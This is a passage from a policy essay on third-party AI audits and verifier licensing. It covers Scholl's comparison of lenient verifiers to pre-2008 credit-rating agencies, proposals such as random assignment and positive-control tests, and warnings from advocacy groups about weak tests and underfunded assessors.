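Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks competition would weaken the checks. He compares verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans and could go to a more compliant agency if one refused to give the top rating. A strict agency risked losing customers immediately, while any punishment for leniency was years away and too small to threaten it.

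Scholl adds that reputation is a weak safeguard. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost its customers after Enron collapsed, but governments have since avoided destroying other large firms because so few remain. He notes that accountants for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of only $745,000. Buyers may not demand strict checks either. Building buyers want their buildings to meet fire codes, but some AI buyers may prefer a lenient verifier because others would bear much of the harm.

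His comparison is strongest for rare disasters, because a verifier could certify a weak defence against biological weapons for years before anyone discovered the mistake. The comparison is less persuasive for false positives, because customers notice wrong refusals and other testers can measure them easily. A verifier that certified a false-positive rate of 0.05% when the true rate was 5% would probably be found out quickly.

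One remedy is to assign verifiers at random, so developers can't choose the most lenient. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to drive better testing. But governments could make verifiers compete on accuracy instead of for clients. A regulator could occasionally give them a system with known faults (a positive control) and renew the licences of those that found the faults. The regulator would need considerable technical skill to do this, and the proposal is partly meant to avoid that need.

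The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, supports careful outside assessment but warns that a poor scheme could protect companies more than the public. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that assessors still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to. A licence cannot fix that problem, and a certificate based on a poor test might make people trust a system too much.

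Money and staff are short under every arrangement. Tech Policy Press describes assessors' funding as brittle and says many are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. The work is also getting more expensive. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that testing several agents on one cybersecurity benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing credits, not counting engineers' time. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will take six people four months to examine four claims.
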